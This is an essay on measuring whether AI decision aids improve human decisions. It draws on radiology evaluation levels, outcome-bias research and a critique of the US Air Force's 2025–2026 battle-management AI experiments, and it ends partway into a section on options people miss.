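# Measuring whether AI decision aids improve human decisions or only multiply options

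## What a decision aid changes and what can be measured

A decision aid is software that gives information, options or a recommendation to the person making a decision. Some aids mark suspicious spots on a scan for a radiologist. Others compare airports for a pilot who cannot land where planned, or draft plans of action for a military staff.

Evaluations of AI decision aids often report things that are easy to count, such as how many options the software produced, how many problems a team got through, and how long that took. The US Air Force reported figures of this kind from a series of experiments in 2025 and 2026. Whether people made better decisions is a separate question, and "better" can mean several things.

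### One decision from start to finish

In *Naturalistic Decision Making*, Klein (1993), a psychologist who studies how experienced people decide in the field, describes a 1988 incident during the Iran-Iraq war. A US Navy cruiser was escorting its unarmed flagship through the Persian Gulf when two Iranian F-4 fighters took off and circled the end of their runway, each orbit a little closer to the ships. They turned on their search radars. Then the lead aircraft turned on its fire control radar, which a pilot uses to lock on to a target before firing a missile. That counted as a hostile act, and the cruiser's commander would have been justified in shooting.

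The commander had to work out what the F-4 pilots intended. He tried to imagine that they meant to attack, but their actions didn't fit. They flew in plain view and kept their radars on even when their circles carried them away from the cruiser, although the Iranians had trouble maintaining those radars and normally used them as little as possible. Everything he saw was consistent with harassment. Once he read the situation that way, he thought of the standard options: warn the jets by radio, break the radar lock, set a minimum range and prepare to fire if they crossed it. The cruiser's electronic warfare coordinator considered chaff, a decoy against missiles, but rejected it because it might have diverted a missile towards the flagship. The commander made his choice, the crew carried it out, and the F-4s eventually flew off.

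A decision aid can supply information while a person is still working out what is going on, list options, or recommend one of them. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, contrast aids that give a finished recommendation with aids that support the person's own reasoning. In one of their studies, airline pilots had to divert to another airport. One version of the aid recommended where to go, while another kept an updated table of the surrounding airports and highlighted possible limitations at each. Pilots took about as long with the table as with the recommendation, and were faster only when they had both. With the table, they were less likely than with the recommendation to follow the aid when it was wrong.

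How to measure a decision aid depends on which part of the decision it supports. In the Gulf, the hard part was reading the pilots' intent. A program that offered the commander a dozen responses would have scored well on a count of options without helping him do that. Klein holds that once experienced people understand a situation, what to do is usually obvious, and that aids that emphasize choosing among actions at the expense of understanding can make performance worse. His evidence comes largely from interviews and field observation of experts, and he grants that comparing options may help novices.

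### A better list, a better choice, a better result

An option is one action the decision-maker could take. Military staffs call it a course of action, and in diagnosis the equivalent is a candidate disease. An option is valid if it could be carried out without breaking a rule or physical limit, even if it isn't the best one. A list of options can improve because it grows longer, because more of its entries are valid, or because it includes a good action the person would have missed.

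A decision aid helps only if the person chooses well. Decision quality means how good the chosen action was given what the person could know at the time. To measure it, an evaluator must set a scoring rule in advance. The outcome is what happened afterwards, such as whether a patient survived or a ship got through.

Outcomes are often slow, rare or expensive to observe, so evaluators use a surrogate measure, something easier to measure that stands in for the outcome. A well-known example is time to treatment in stroke care, which hospitals track because brain tissue dies while an artery stays blocked. Van Leeuwen, de Rooij and colleagues (2021), in *How does artificial intelligence in radiology improve efficiency and health outcomes?*, cite preliminary studies in which software that alerts the stroke team cut the average time between scan and intervention from 281 minutes to 243. A surrogate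 is useful only if research links it to the outcome patients care about, as other research links time to treatment with disability.

Two further measures concern speed. End-to-end decision time runs from when a problem appears to when a person commits to an action, including time spent checking the aid's output. Throughput is the number of problems handled in a given period. Neither measures decision quality, since a team could double its throughput while its decisions get better, get worse or stay the same.

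### Why results mislead

Judging a decision by how it turns out can mislead, because a good decision made under uncertainty can end badly. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man who has had to stop work because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Without the operation, the man can expect ten more years. With it, he has a 92% chance of fifteen, which averages 13.8, as well as relief from the pain, so the decision looks defensible. Yet if a hundred physicians made this choice for a hundred such men, about eight of the men would die from the operation, even though their physicians had chosen no worse than the other ninety-two. A bad decision can also turn out well, as it usually does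 when a driver overtakes on a blind bend.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome, a tendency called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey asked twenty students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), and reminded them to judge the quality of the thinking. The physician's decision to operate averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. The researchers later asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count, and seven said no, though those seven had also shown the bias.

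A death might suggest that the physician overlooked something, so a later experiment in the same work used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing to overlook. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated a man's decision to give up a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. In another experiment, 111 students said how willing they were to let a fellow student choose card decks for them, with money depending on drawing a red card. Willingness tended to rise after the other student won and fall after the student lost, even in a condition where the losers had reasoned better. These losers had drawn a black card from a deck of unknown composition and sensibly switched to an ordinary one, while the winners had drawn a red card from the unknown deck and switched away from it.

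The effect also appeared in a much larger sample than the 20 students tested in 1988. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after success and 0.68 after failure. Unlike most of the 1988 students, most of these participants thought the outcome should count, so part of the gap may reflect their beliefs rather than an error. But the few dozen who said it should not count still rated the decision higher after success, 1.71 against 0.96. No group judged the decision without hearing the ending, so the study cannot show how much of the gap comes from credit for success and how much from blame for failure.

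Baron and Hershey name two fair uses of outcomes. When a judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reasonable but fallible sign that the decision was made badly. And over a series of similar decisions, people can learn the odds from the results. Neither use justifies judging a single decision by its outcome when the judge already has all the facts that the decision-maker had.

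Knowing the outcome can distort an evaluation of a decision aid. If the aided team in an exercise wins by luck, observers who know it won will tend to rate its decisions higher and give the software credit it didn't earn. Judgments of the cruiser's commander were open to the same risk, because if one of the F-4s had fired, the same decision, made on the same information, would have struck many people as reckless. Klein himself declines to call it right or wrong and says only that it worked out.

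### Two readings of "improves human judgment"

The claim that an aid improves human judgment can mean that people decide better while using it, or that their own judgment has improved and would stay better without it. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, made this distinction for computers in education. They distinguished effects *with* a technology, which occur while person and machine work together, from effects *of* a technology, which remain when the person works alone. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies*, an essay that takes up the distinction, compares this to playing with a metronome. A pianist may play more rhythmically while it ticks without having become a more rhythmical pianist.

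The two claims need different tests. To test the partnership, an evaluator compares people who have the aid with a baseline of similar people working on comparable problems without it. To test the person's own judgment, the evaluator has to take the aid away and compare what the person can do with what they could do before using it. Good results on the first test are no evidence about the second, since someone can do excellent work with an aid while their own skill stays the same or declines. Salomon and colleagues argue that both kinds of effect depend on the person's mindful engagement, which is a reason to doubt that people learn much from approving recommendations they have barely read. The importance of the lasting effect depends on the setting, and it matters a good deal to a crew whose network may go down during an attack.

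### A ladder for the measures

Medicine faced a similar problem of multiple measures earlier, when evaluating scanners. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) sorts the evidence into six levels, from the technical quality of the image up to costs and benefits for society. Success at each level is necessary but not sufficient for success at the levels above it, so a better image does not guarantee a better diagnosis, and a better diagnosis does not guarantee a healthier patient. Researchers have since adapted the scheme to AI software in radiology, and it applies fairly well to decision aids in general.

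| Level | What it covers in medical imaging | Counterpart for a decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | Image quality; for AI, whether the software runs reliably, and how fast | Number of options produced; seconds of computing time |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | How often the reading is correct; for AI, the software's accuracy on its own | Share of options that are valid; share of advice that is correct |
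| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Whether the information changes the clinician's view of the case | The person's understanding of the situation; end-to-end decision time |
| 4. Therapeutic | Whether the treatment plan changes | The action that the person chooses |
| 5. Patient outcome | Survival, illness, quality of life | What happened after the decision |
| 6. Societal | Costs set against health gains | Costs set against benefits for everyone affected |

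Boverhof, Redekop and colleagues (2024), in *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)*, illustrate the levels with an imaginary stroke program. The program first has to process brain scans consistently (level 1) and find blocked arteries accurately (level 2). Level 3 is whether it speeds up the radiologist's diagnosis, level 4 is whether more patients then have the clot removed, and level 5 is whether patients have less long-term brain damage. Level 6 covers costs and health gains for society. RADAR also has a seventh level, for whether these results hold up in a particular hospital.

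Option counts are the lowest level of evidence. They describe the software's output, and an evaluator can collect them without anyone making a decision. Checking how many of the options are valid provides level 2 evidence, which also doesn't require a decision-maker.

Time measures are harder to place because their level depends on what is timed. Boverhof and colleagues put the software's processing speed on level 1 and a faster diagnostic workflow on level 3. Time to stroke treatment belongs higher because it concerns what is done for the patient, though on level 5 it is only a surrogate. Throughput also falls on different levels. The number of problems the software processed belongs on level 1, while the number people resolved with its help involves level 3. That second count becomes evidence for level 6 only when someone weighs the saved labour against the costs, including those of mistakes.

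Fryback and Thornbury framed levels 3 and 4 in terms of whether the clinician's thinking changed and whether the plan changed. Either change can be for the worse. More clot removals, for example, are an improvement only if the right patients are having them. To draw a conclusion about decision quality from a level 4 finding, an evaluator has to judge whether the new choices were better than the old ones.

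The rule that the lower levels are necessary also has an exception outside imaging. Zhang and Reicherts describe a chatbot that asked stock investors probing questions about their planned trades and got them to weigh points they had neglected. It changed how they thought even though it gave no answers whose accuracy could be measured on level 2.

The history of mammography software in the United States shows that the lower levels are not sufficient. In 2002 the country approved reimbursement for software that marks suspect areas on mammograms, and sales rose quickly. Van Leeuwen and colleagues recount that large studies in 2007 and 2015 then found that the software did not improve detection rates in clinical practice, and that the separate payment ended.

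AI products still have less evidence at the higher levels. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, surveyed 173 with European approval, using papers published up to March 2023. Two thirds had some peer-reviewed evidence, up from 36% in an earlier survey of 100 products, and 31% had evidence from level 3 or above, up from 18%.

Not every product needs evidence at every level. In the earlier survey, *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) sensibly argue that the proof required depends on the intended use. If software only takes a measurement that a radiologist would otherwise take by hand, accuracy at level 2 may be enough, and trials of patient outcomes might do little except raise the price. A vendor who claims that a product improves people's decisions needs evidence that starts at level 3, because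 the lower levels test the software without anyone making a decision.

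## What the US Air Force experiments counted

The US Air Force credits new software with making battle decisions faster and better. Its evidence comes from experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. "Decision advantage" means deciding faster and better than an opponent. In each sprint, programmers spent a week or two writing software for air battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The battle managers then tried it in a simulated battle.

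The experiments took place in Las Vegas at the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, an Air Force unit that tests command and control tools. They followed the Transformational Model, which the service began developing in 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. Each decision leads to the next. A battle manager decides what to do about an object of interest, then picks a weapon, then plans the operation around it. The 2025 experiments tested software for these three steps, one at a time.

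### DASH 1: what can be done about this?

The first sprint, in April 2025, dealt with a step called "perceive actionable entity", in which the battle manager works out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable for a given entity, such as a target to strike or a unit to resupply. Four companies and a team of Air Force programmers wrote the tools, and US and Canadian battle managers used them. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, an official release, describes two phases. The battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools to set a baseline, then faced "similar but not identical" scenarios with the new software.

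The results depend on two terms. A "Battle Effect" is a recommendation that respects limits such as the rules of engagement and the time available, not something that happened in the battle. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team behind the series, used the term for a valid solution. Henley doesn't define a "dilemma". The closest to a definition came later from Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the Las Vegas unit. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he called weather "a dilemma, an input", something the crew has to discuss and find a way around. In that sense, a dilemma is any problem the scenario gives the crew, and a count of dilemmas measures throughput.

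Cannon reported that the human-machine team's average decision time fell seven-fold. He also said that the software responded to more than twice as many dilemmas as the humans alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

Only the seven-fold figure describes people working with the software. The counts of dilemmas and solutions describe the software's output, which it can produce without any battle manager reading it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported that the tools doubled the number of dilemmas that humans were able to address, which would mean that people got through more work. But Cannon's wording supports only the weaker claim that the software ran on more problems.

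The two counts also overlap, because software that covers more dilemmas will produce more valid solutions even if it offers no more for each one. The software produced three times as many solutions for more than twice as many dilemmas, which is less than one and a half times as many per dilemma. Most of the extra solutions therefore came from covering more dilemmas.

"On par" could refer to the number of errors or to the error rate. If a crew proposes 20 actions and 4 are wrong, software with the same error rate and three times as many valid solutions would propose 60 actions, of which 12 are wrong, and someone has to catch all 12. If Cannon meant the number of errors, the software would have made only 4 mistakes in 52 proposals, which is an improvement. The official account of the next experiment refers to error rates, so Cannon probably meant the rate. In that case the software's options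 were no better on average than the crew's, and Cannon's statement that machine support improved decision quality needs other evidence.

### DASH 2: which weapon?

The second sprint, in July 2025, covered "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop why this takes people so long (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). A harder task might need one weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link between them. The battle manager also has to consider the weather and the risk to civilians. Six companies and one Air Force team wrote tools that ranked the available combinations, often with reasons for the ranking.

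According to Henley in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the software made a recommendation in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than crews working without it. In one hour, two of the companies each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems.

The 6,000 solutions, or 300 per problem, measure how widely the software searched. With three minutes per problem, a person trying to read them all would have had 0.6 seconds for each. Nobody had to, because the tools ranked their output, so the battle manager depended on the few top-ranked options. The Air Force has not published how good those options were or how often battle managers picked one of them.

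Henley reports that the software was as accurate as people, which is hard to reconcile with a headline about boosting accuracy. She adds that 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%, though the higher figure is a projection. Henley doesn't say whether this company was one of the two with 6,000 solutions. If it was, about 1,800 of its solutions were invalid.

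Other officials gave figures that don't match these. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the series, described the results from memory to The War Zone for *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Colonel John Ohlund, who had become the team's director, and Senior Airman Besner Carranza, a battle manager, spoke to DefenseScoop.

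| Account | Speed | Number of options |
|---|---|---|
| Henley | Software took under 10 seconds | Software produced 30 times more |
| Ohlund | Software was 16 times as fast | Software produced 30 times as many |
| Carranza | People took about 10 minutes without the software | No figure |
| Claude | Software took about 8 seconds, people 16 minutes | Software produced 10, people 3 |

The times Claude gave make the software 120 times as fast as people, not 16. If the software took under ten seconds and was 16 times as fast, people would have needed less than two minutes and forty seconds, which contradicts what both Carranza and Claude said. Claude's option counts give a ratio of about three, a tenth of the official ratio.

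The accounts may describe different things. Ohlund's sixteen-fold figure might cover the whole process, including the time a person spent on the software's list, which would mean that 16 minutes became one. Someone might also have misreported "sixteen minutes" as "sixteen times". Claude's ten options might be a shortlist that the operators saw, while the official figure might count everything the software generated. These are guesses, because the Air Force has not published when the clock started and stopped or what counted as one option. Without those definitions, nobody can compare "30 times more options" with a figure for another product.

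Claude was also more cautious about quality. He said that the machine's courses of action "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a human would have to check them for the foreseeable future. He gave the example of software that paired a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can blind the sensor. Mohan also said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognize a message. If a person has to check for such mistakes, the eight seconds are only the first part of the total decision time.

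### DASH 3: what is the plan?

In the third sprint, in September 2025, the software had to generate whole courses of action, such as a plan for a strike or for moving aircraft away from a damaged base. Each plan had to cover fuel, timing, routes, risk, supporting forces and similar details. Seven teams again wrote the tools, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

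This event produced the series' strongest result on quality. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the options people produced. People typically took around 19 minutes. Ohlund said the software took under a minute and was up to 90% faster than traditional methods. A 90% cut from 19 minutes would leave almost two minutes, so he may have used a different baseline for that figure.

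The comparison sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. The Air Force has not published how the other tools scored, or how the best human crew did. Picking the best tool after seeing the scores also tends to overstate how good it is. If seven tools were all valid 85% of the time and each was scored on 40 plans, chance alone would usually lift the top score to about 92%. Luck of that size can't explain a gap of 49 points, but it does make 97% an unreliable estimate of how the same tool would do next time.

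In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund gave several reasons for caution about the human figure. The organizers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under heavy time pressure. Most of the operators knew air operations, but they had one hour to solve problems that also involved space, cyber and naval forces, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the event was unclassified, they worked with approximations of the networks and weapons data they normally use.

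People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile and jammer statistics. Unlike the best tools, people forgot parts of it when they were busy. But the company behind the 97% figure had prepared the material for its tool by putting all the data into a consistent form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance. The result therefore compares well-prepared software with people working partly outside their field.

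That may be a fair picture of the first days of a war involving every service at once. It is much less representative of ordinary air operations, where battle managers have years of practice and would probably do much better than 48%. In the first two sprints, after all, human and software errors were about equal.

The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Henley doesn't say whether the scoring of plans took weather into account. Claude's example of a bad recommendation in the previous sprint was a failure to allow for cloud, so we can't tell from the 97% whether the developers had fixed that kind of mistake.

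Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning outputs that were made up or unrelated to the problem. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, was positive but more measured, describing some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a starting point. Her remark is compatible with a high validity score, because a plan can break no rules and still need work before anyone would want to carry it out.

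All the DASH 3 figures compare software alone with people alone. The Air Force published no figure for the plans that people made with the software's help, although that is how it intends to use the tools.

### The 2026 events: less published

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three steps in the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). Six companies and a military team built the tools, and members of the Space Force worked alongside the air battle managers. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported that each simulation linked tools from three teams.

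*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes three linked tools. The first recommends actions against a target, the second ranks weapons or other capabilities for each action, and the third adds supporting forces to each pairing. If the first tool suggests five actions and the second finds ten ways to carry out each, the third must plan support for 50 pairings. Because the count multiplies at each step, a linked system can produce a very long list even if its components are mediocre.

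Errors can build up when tools are linked. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. The Air Force has not published a validity figure for the linked system, which is what a battle manager would use.

MASH also produced less evidence about speed than the headlines suggest. Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool they completed five or six. His remark does concern people working with the software, but it is one officer's account, and his team had a week of practice in between. Elizabeth Frost, who led the event for the Air Force Research Laboratory, described a remarkable increase in the volume and quality of the courses of action during the second week. She credited the developers' quick response to feedback and gave no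 numbers. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was "ongoing" and that the first trends mirrored the earlier successes.

The next DASH, in July 2026, came with no performance figures. Henley's U.S. Air Force article, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes software that assessed each baseline run and each run with the companies' tools in real time, and showed the results to operators and developers. Frost concluded that a well-designed team of people and software can free up an operator's mental resources. The researchers did have data relevant to this conclusion, since a photo caption in the article describes specialists analyzing operator workload on July 22.

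Ohlund said that the series was moving towards ambiguous problems in which operators weigh trade-offs and no answer is perfect. These problems are closer to what commanders face in war, but they will make the results harder to score. Checking that a plan breaks no rules is fairly simple, but it is of little use when every reasonable plan passes and the hard part is choosing between them.

### Weak points in the comparisons

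In DASH 1 the crews worked first without the software and then with it. Anything they learned in the first run about the simulation, the problems or each other would have helped them in the second, and that gain would have appeared to come from the software. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, and that the event had made him think about space, naval and cyber assets. Someone who learns that much in two weeks may well do better at the end even without a new tool.

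Using similar but not identical scenarios was sensible, since crews could have repeated their earlier answers to identical ones. But the second scenario may have been easier. Henley doesn't report how the organizers matched the difficulty, or whether some crews took the scenarios in the opposite order.

The developers in DASH 2 first watched crews work without machine help, then built their tools around what they saw. During the 45-minute practice runs, they often sat beside the battle managers and took their advice. This approach helps developers make useful software, but it makes the final demonstration a poor test because the people using the tools had helped shape them. A crew that had never met the developers might get less out of the same tools.

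The Air Force has not published how many crews took part, how many decisions they made or how much the results varied. An average can mislead without that information. For example, if a crew makes nine decisions in 5 minutes each and a tenth in 95 minutes, its average is 14 minutes. If it takes 2 minutes for every decision with the software, its average is seven times as fast, but its typical decision is only two and a half times as fast. The published information doesn't rule out a pattern like this behind the seven-fold result in DASH 1.

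The releases also don't identify who judged whether an option was valid, or what rule they used. If the judges knew which options came from the software, their expectations could have influenced the scores, much as knowing the outcome influenced ratings in Baron and Hershey's experiments. A fair comparison would need to address each of these problems before the first run.

A better-designed experiment with the same measures could still fail to show whether the aids improve decisions. Even the seven-fold cut in decision time reaches only the third level of Fryback and Thornbury's hierarchy. The Air Force has published no figures on which actions the battle managers chose, or on whether those choices were better than their unaided ones.

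### The Air Force's case

The Air Force measured more than speed. It reported error or validity figures for all three sprints in 2025, including some unflattering ones, such as the 70% for one company's tool in DASH 2. Its interest in accuracy predates DASH. Brown's *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war* describes a 2024 exercise that measured the speed, scale and accuracy of the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Many software trials have no baseline, but Finney told SIGNAL Media that a new capability has to be measured against something, or nobody can know that it is an improvement.

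The experiments also had purposes besides testing the effect on people. Ohlund said his team wanted to find out whether companies could supply tools that the service could buy and use quickly, and whether the Transformational Model worked as a guide for building them. Reporting the best tool's result is reasonable for that purpose, since the Air Force would want to buy that tool. Close cooperation between developers and battle managers makes sense too, because the service uses what they learn to write its requirements for future software. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the model, told DefenseScoop, "We're not professional scientists," but added that they were trying to follow the scientific method.

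The evidence on that narrower question is fairly strong. Programmers with two weeks or less wrote software that matched human error rates in the first two sprints, and in the third the best tool far outscored people on unfamiliar problems. The tools were prototypes, and Ohlund said none of those in DASH 3 was ready for operational use. He also said that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps. Showing that the tools improve human judgment would take different evidence, some of which the Air Force may already have. Its human performance specialists recorded operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2, and workload again in July 2026. As of early December 2026, the service does not appear to have released those data or a technical report on any of the events.

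## When a longer list of options leads to a better choice

Extra options improve a decision only if the person chooses one that is better than any they already had in mind. The Air Force's "30 times more options" could therefore improve decisions a great deal or not at all.

### What extra options are worth

Suppose the quality of the options follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of s. (About two thirds of the options then lie within s of the average.) A person rates each of n options and takes the one with the highest rating. The ratings are imperfect, and their correlation with true quality is r, which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for perfect judgment. On average, the chosen option beats the average option on the list by

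r × s × d(n)

Here d(n) is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.85 for 3 draws, 1.54 for 10 and about 2.88 for 300.

The formula starts from the highest of n ratings, which lies on average d(n) standard deviations above the mean rating. But part of any high rating is error, so the option's true quality is only r times as far above the mean as its rating.

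Suppose options are scored on a 100-point scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation (s) of 10, and r is the correlation between the chooser's ratings and the options' true scores. Someone who picks from 3 options with an r of 0.8 gets an average score of 56.8. The average is 57.7 with 10 options and an r of 0.5, and 55.8 with 300 options and an r of 0.2. The longest list gives the worst result, although its best option would typically score about 79, compared with 58 for the best of 3.

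This table gives the gain for other combinations, in standard deviations:

| Options on the list | r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 1.63 | 1.02 | 0.41 |
| 300 | 2.30 | 1.44 | 0.58 |

Within each column, a longer list is always better, but each added option helps less than the one before. Going from 3 options to 10 adds about as much as going from 10 to 50. The gain is also proportional to r, the accuracy of the ratings, so halving r halves the benefit of the whole list.

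Someone who can rate 3 options with an r of 0.8 would choose equally well from 300 if r fell to about 0.24. Accuracy can therefore drop a lot before a longer list leads to a worse choice, so the formula alone is no argument against long lists. Long lists do harm when there is so much to read that people judge much less accurately, or when reading takes time they don't have.

People who judge a long list poorly also overrate the option they choose. With 300 options and an r of 0.2, the winning option looks 2.88 standard deviations better than average but is only 0.58 better. On the 100-point scale, the person would believe they had found a 79 but would have a 56. An evaluator who asks operators how good their chosen plan was would get inflated ratings.

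The gain is measured from the average option on the list, so a low average can cancel the benefit of a longer list. If the software's options average 45 and the crew's own average 50, picking from 10 of the software's options with an r of 0.5 gives 52.7. The crew would do better picking from 3 of its own options with an r of 0.8.

Near-duplicates also reduce the gain. A list of 300 options may be one plan repeated with small changes to the timing or the aircraft. If three quarters of the variance in quality is shared by the whole list, for instance because every option rests on the same reading of the situation, the standard deviation within the list is halved, and so is the gain.

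### When the software does the ranking

A tool that ranks its own options does part of the choosing. Suppose it generates 300 options and its ranking correlates 0.5 with their true quality. A person who always accepts the top option gains 1.44 standard deviations without reading the other 299. A person who chooses among the top three can gain about 1.7 if their own judgment correlates 0.5 with the part of quality the ranking missed.

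A long list can therefore be useful even if nobody reads most of it, provided the ranking is accurate enough. This is the best argument for tools that search widely and show few options. If the ranking correlates only 0.2 with true quality, accepting the top option of 300 gains 0.58, which is less than a careful choice among 3. If a vendor reports 300 options but not the ranking's accuracy, readers can't tell whether the long list is useful.

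### Time and validity

At ten seconds per option, a person needs 50 minutes to review 300 options. The crews in the Air Force's second sprint had about three minutes per problem, enough to skim 18 options at that speed or study 3 for a minute each. Since d(18) is 1.82, skimming 18 gives a better result than studying 3 unless rushing cuts r by more than half. Ten seconds may be plenty for choosing between airports on a map, but it is very little for judging a strike plan in which fuel, weather and escorts all have to fit together, so r could easily fall by that much for strike plans.

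Options also have to be valid. In the third sprint, 48% of people's options and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid. If a crew proposes three options, each with an independent 48% chance of being valid, there is an 86% chance that at least one is valid (1 − 0.52³). The crew would need six options to match the 97% chance that a single plan from the tool is valid. It would then have to work out which of the six were valid, while the tool's user would have one plan to check.

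The 86% also overstates the crew's chance of having a valid option, because options from one source often share a mistake. If all three rest on the same wrong belief about the enemy's position, they fail together, and that chance drops back towards 48%. Software has the same weakness. On a cloudy day, a tool that ignores cloud will be wrong about every infrared weapon on its list, however long the list is.

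### Experts and their first idea

Options are random draws in the formula, but experienced people don't think of options at random. Much of the research that favors short lists starts from this observation.

Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders about the most difficult urban fires they had faced. The researchers expected each commander to have compared a small number of options, perhaps two, but the commanders insisted that they had hardly ever compared any. Klein developed the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. In this model, a commander recognizes a fire as a familiar type, and a typical response comes to mind. He imagines carrying it out. If he finds no problem, he goes ahead, and if he finds one, he adapts the plan or drops it and tries another. He may consider several options this way, but he takes the first that will work without weighing them against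 each other.

If Klein is right, an expert's first idea is already far better than a random option. Suppose it is 1.5 standard deviations better than the average possible action. Someone choosing from ten random options would need almost perfect judgment to do as well, because nine or ten of them would usually be worse than the expert's first idea.

Klein's evidence is weakened by its reliance on people's memories of their own thinking. A commander who dismissed an option within a second may not remember having had it. Experiments in sport avoid this problem by asking people for their options on the spot. In Johnson and Raab's *Take The First* (2003), handball players named the options they saw in game situations and then chose one. About 60% settled on the first one they had named, and players who named one or two options chose correctly more often than those who named five or six. This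 doesn't prove that the extra options caused the worse choices, because unsure players probably name more options, and a confusing situation would produce both more ideas and more mistakes.

More recent work in chess suggests that the quality of a player's first idea depends on the player's skill. In an earlier experiment with 34 players, many of them very strong, the quality of moves fell from the first one named to the second and third. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 92 weaker players in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*. For each of four positions, a player had 15 seconds to name a move, 45 seconds to add others, and four minutes to calculate and choose the best. Players named about two moves on average and kept their first in 37% of cases. Their first move was not reliably better than the later ones.

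Two further results from the chess experiment count against a simple rule that fewer options are better. The researchers predicted that stronger players would name fewer moves, but players with higher ratings in fast games named more. Raab and colleagues also conclude that quick choices were no worse than considered ones, but this is hard to reconcile with their own averages. Experts gave moves made under time pressure an average rating of 2.32, and moves made with time to think 2.93.

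### Mixing the computer's options with one's own

All these people thought of their own options. A decision aid adds options from outside, and the person has to fit them in with those they were already considering. Endsley and Kaber tested this arrangement in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people ran a simulated control task in which the person, the computer or both could generate options, select one and carry it out. Performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated the options jointly than when either did so alone.

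This result raises doubts about the many aids that list suggestions next to the user's own ideas. One likely reason is that users have to think up options and read the computer's in the time they previously had for only one of these tasks. But the study used a single laboratory task with thirty participants, and software that explains or ranks its options well might not have the same effect. Including a condition in which the software alone supplies the options would help evaluators avoid mistaking a problem with the mixed arrangement for a fault in the software's ideas.

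Psychologists call the harm done by too many options choice overload, and they disagree about how common it is. Raab and colleagues describe a 2010 meta-analysis by Scheibehenne and others that pooled 50 studies and found effects in both directions. Even for the same task, people sometimes chose better with more options and sometimes with fewer. Most of the studies did not systematically assess how experienced the participants were or how long they had to decide, both of which matter a great deal in an emergency. Raab and colleagues also cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, and they conclude that the effect may depend on the person, the task and the situation. An evaluator therefore has no general figure to rely on and needs to test the length of the list with the intended users, working at the intended speed.

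### Options that people miss

The best argument for longer lists is that people overlook good options, and skill in choosing can't help them pick an option that isn't on the list.

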